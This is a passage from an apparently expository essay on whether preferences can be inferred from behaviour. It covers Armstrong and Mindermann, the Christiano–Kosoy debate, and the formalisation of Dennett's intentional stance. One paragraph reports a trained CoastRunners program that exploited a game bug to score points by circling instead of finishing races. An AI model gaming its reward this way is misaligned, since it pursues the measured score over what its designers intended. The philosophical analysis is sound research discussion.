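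*Learning human preferences* describes this as a gap between levels of knowledge. *Black-box* knowledge is the full policy. *White-box* knowledge adds the algorithm, including its unlabelled modules and connections. *Structured white-box* knowledge adds labels such as "beliefs" and "preferences". Armstrong thinks that simplicity is a good guide for inferring an algorithm from a policy, but not for inferring labels from an algorithm. If the only requirement on beliefs and preferences is that they feed into something that selects actions, an observer can swap their labels. The observer can also reduce both to wires and treat the rest of the program as the action selector, which gives the indifferent pair again.

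Further requirements rule out some of these labellings. For example, preferences should change more slowly than beliefs when the agent observes something new. This would help distinguish preferences from beliefs, but not from habits, which also change slowly. For humans, an observer could add that shouting and a red face are signs of anger, or that people's preferences rarely change suddenly without a personal crisis. A handful of such rules might be enough to sort a brain into its parts, but beliefs, preferences and biases may be so entangled that even a great many rules would not separate them.

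Armstrong proposes that the basic unit of human preference is a mental model of a situation with a label marking some outcome as better or worse. He hopes that neuroscience will find such models in the brain. The critic of his extraction proposal replied that when someone imagines what another person would like, their brain also contains a model and a label, but the preference belongs to the other person. The observer therefore needs a rule about whose labels count. The critic added that most neuroscientists would probably say they couldn't do this within ten years, though she considered it the most promising approach to learning values.

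*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) gives a more formal way to examine a machine's internals. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem in which an agent pursues a goal while seeing only part of the state. The observer checks whether the machine's internal states change as beliefs about the hidden part should, and whether its actions are the best ones for the goal under those beliefs. A machine can fail this check, but the observer has to propose the goal first.

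### Knowing how the agent was built

An engineer who wrote a chess program to score positions and pick the move with the highest score knows its design without having to infer it. If a minus sign has slipped in, the engineer can find it by reading the code, even though the program's games might fit several explanations. In this case, the way the program was made justifies the choice of design class, and methods that assume a known design can start from it.

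Even so, the engineer has to decide what counts as the program's preference, as with the chess programs that overvalue their bishops. Knowing what the engineer intended is enough to decide this only if we assume the program's preference is the one its maker meant it to have.

The engineer of a trained system knows how the training worked but doesn't write the resulting behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a program trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It found a bug that let it collect a high score by crashing round in circles, and never finished the course. An observer who relied on the designers' intention would have inferred that it wanted to win races, but the training score explains the circling much better.

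But a high training score doesn't show that the program wants the score. It may have learned to pursue something that went along with the score during training, or just learned a routine that worked. The program would behave differently in each of these cases if the bug disappeared, so new tests could help to tell them apart. Knowing the training procedure therefore restricts the class to systems that would have done well in training, which is a much looser restriction than knowing the design.

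Evolution raises the same difficulty for people. Researchers on *resource rationality* try to explain biases as the best use of limited thinking time, perhaps in our ancestors' environment. This could in theory tell an observer which designs to expect in humans. Armstrong and Mindermann object that it would be extremely difficult in practice, and that it assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they consider plainly false. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, similarly thinks that any principled answer to what the human brain optimises would most likely be something like reproductive success. A helper who accepted that answer would treat a person's use of contraception as a mistake and try to correct it.

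### Does a person have values to extract?

Christiano doubts that there is a hidden set of values for the observer to find. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, he gives the observer unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after every possible sequence of observations. The observer must then find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the easy problem because real observers have much less to work with, and he thinks it remains wide open.

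Christiano's main concern is how to tell behaviour worth keeping from behaviour worth correcting. A perfectly accurate model of an expert lets a machine do only as well as the expert. To do better, the machine needs to know which parts of the expert's behaviour to leave out, and making the model more accurate, the usual way to improve it, doesn't help with this. Christiano thinks that a model of all the ways people fall short would be no easier to write than a complete model of what they do. Simple models of error work in narrow tasks where people are nearly rational, such as driving from one place to another, but probably not in designing a city or running a company. He accepts that cognitive science might one day supply the answer, but thinks it more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined.

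In a discussion with Christiano, Kosoy objected that without real values she couldn't see what would make any choice right or wrong, or why life would be better than death. Christiano answered with some simple ways in which people might not maximise fixed preferences, even imperfectly. A person might consist of several processes that want different things. Their preferences might change over time, or depend on which options they have. They might also have conflicting preferences about their own preferences, and resolve the conflict differently depending on the order in which they thought about them. Christiano expected real people to be messier than any of these models, and he doubted Kosoy really believed that such people couldn't make right or wrong decisions.

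Kosoy replied that people who discover a bias in themselves usually say they were stupid to do one thing and should have done another, not that they no longer know what they want. She concluded that a utility function is the right standard for judging decisions, even if it describes behaviour badly, and that we should be able to infer it from behaviour. Otherwise, she thought, values would have to exist outside the physical universe.

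Her examples show that people make mistakes, but people can make mistakes without having a complete set of values. A woman who boards the wrong bus to work has made a mistake by her own plan for the morning, even if she couldn't rank every possible life. Values could also be entirely physical without being recoverable from behaviour, since a brain contains more than can be learned from its policy. Christiano agreed that there are utility functions people would be happy to see a machine maximise, but disagreed about whether anyone could find one by working backwards from behaviour.

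He preferred to ask what a person would conclude after very long deliberation. In one version of this proposal, a simulated human sits in a virtual room for as long as she needs, then types out a utility function. The machine could never run the whole simulation, so it would act on its best estimate of the result, as people do with other questions they can't answer exactly. This requires the machine to predict people, but not to divide their behaviour into goals and errors. We can also check short-term predictions about people against what they do, whereas if a method for extracting values were faulty, we would see no sign of it.

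Kosoy thought this approach might work, but she expected a good method of inference to reach the same result without anyone specifying the room. She also doubted that a machine could reason effectively about a simulation that needs so much computation. As in her example of the pills, she would give most weight to what an agent does when it has time to think, so the two proposals are more similar than the dispute suggests.

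Deliberation also rests on normative assumptions. Someone has to decide what the person in the room may read, whom she may talk to, and why her final view should overrule what she wants today. If her conclusions depend on the order in which she considers things, she could reach different ones in two equally good rooms. For the machine to rely on what she types, we must also assume that she types the answer she rates highest. That is a reasonable assumption about the design of humans, but a value avoider with the same terminal would type the answer it rated lowest.

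### Preferences as a useful description

Perhaps there is no fact about what an agent really wants, and ascribing a preference is only a convenient way to describe the agent. This view often starts from Dennett's intentional stance, under which an observer may treat a thing as an agent when that helps to predict what it does.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) express part of this idea mathematically. Given a system's full policy, they ask which combinations of goal and belief would make it optimal. Each combination consists of an imagined environment and a success signal, which the system may not be able to see. The system counts as optimal if it maximises the probability of succeeding at least once. Unlike most work in inverse reinforcement learning, this approach lets the observer vary the environment along with the goal, because the system may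 believe it is in a very different environment from its actual one.

Every system fits some combination, because any behaviour is optimal if nothing the system does affects its chance of success. A stricter test is whether the behaviour is the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues state that a behaviour can pass this test exactly when it isn't random, and the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), contains the proof. For any such behaviour, we can imagine an environment in which even one departure from it makes success impossible. An observer therefore couldn't recognise agents by whether their behaviour is optimal for some goal.

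The surviving descriptions can differ greatly. Suppose a program has two chances to warn a ship and gets no reply. The first signal arrives 90 per cent of the time, and the ship then sails north. Otherwise the ship stays in the south. The program aims its second signal south. We can describe the program as certain that the first signal failed, or as believing that the first signal probably arrived but that a second warning would matter only if it hadn't. The program's behaviour is optimal under both descriptions. McGregor and colleagues prove that an observer can always update a description over time in the first way, by revising the system's supposed beliefs as if the system had not yet succeeded. They regard having several permissible descriptions as a strength of their approach.

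This freedom is restricted when the system's abilities are limited. For example, a driver might need the second exit from a road but be unable to remember whether he has passed the first. If he always turns off, he takes the first exit, and if he never does, he misses both. His best plan is to turn off with probability one half at each exit, which succeeds one time in four. According to McGregor and colleagues, no description of such a forgetful agent gives it beliefs that update as their theorem requires.

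They acknowledge that their framework doesn't capture Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is much more useful for some systems than for others. The framework shows which descriptions are consistent but not which are better. A reader of *Learning human preferences* gave an example of what makes one better. When hockey teams change ends for the second period, someone who has described each team by its aim only has to change one detail, while someone who has listed the players' movements has to start again. This is a reason to expect that very different observers would find some of the same preferences useful to ascribe.

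Another reader compared values to the files on a computer. A physicist could predict everything the computer does without mentioning files, and many strange definitions of "file" would fit the same particles, but few people would conclude that computers don't have files. However, we can check a definition of "file" by opening a file, and no check for a preference is as widely accepted.

If preferences are only useful descriptions, identifiability has to mean something weaker than recovering a hidden truth. A preference is then identifiable for a given purpose when every description good enough for that purpose leads to the same conclusion. "It wants tea" is good enough for predicting which drink a value avoider will take, and the longer description involving water and a misplaced minus sign adds nothing. But for a host who wants to please the agent, the two descriptions lead to opposite drinks,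 and the host can't choose between them by comparing their predictions. Armstrong thinks it makes little practical difference whether people regard the missing assumption as true or as a choice they made because it agrees with their intuitions. That holds only as long as everyone's intuitions agree. If two hosts disagree about the value avoider, one who thinks there is a fact about what it wants can suppose that the other is mistaken, while one who thinks the assumption is a choice can only say that they chose differently.
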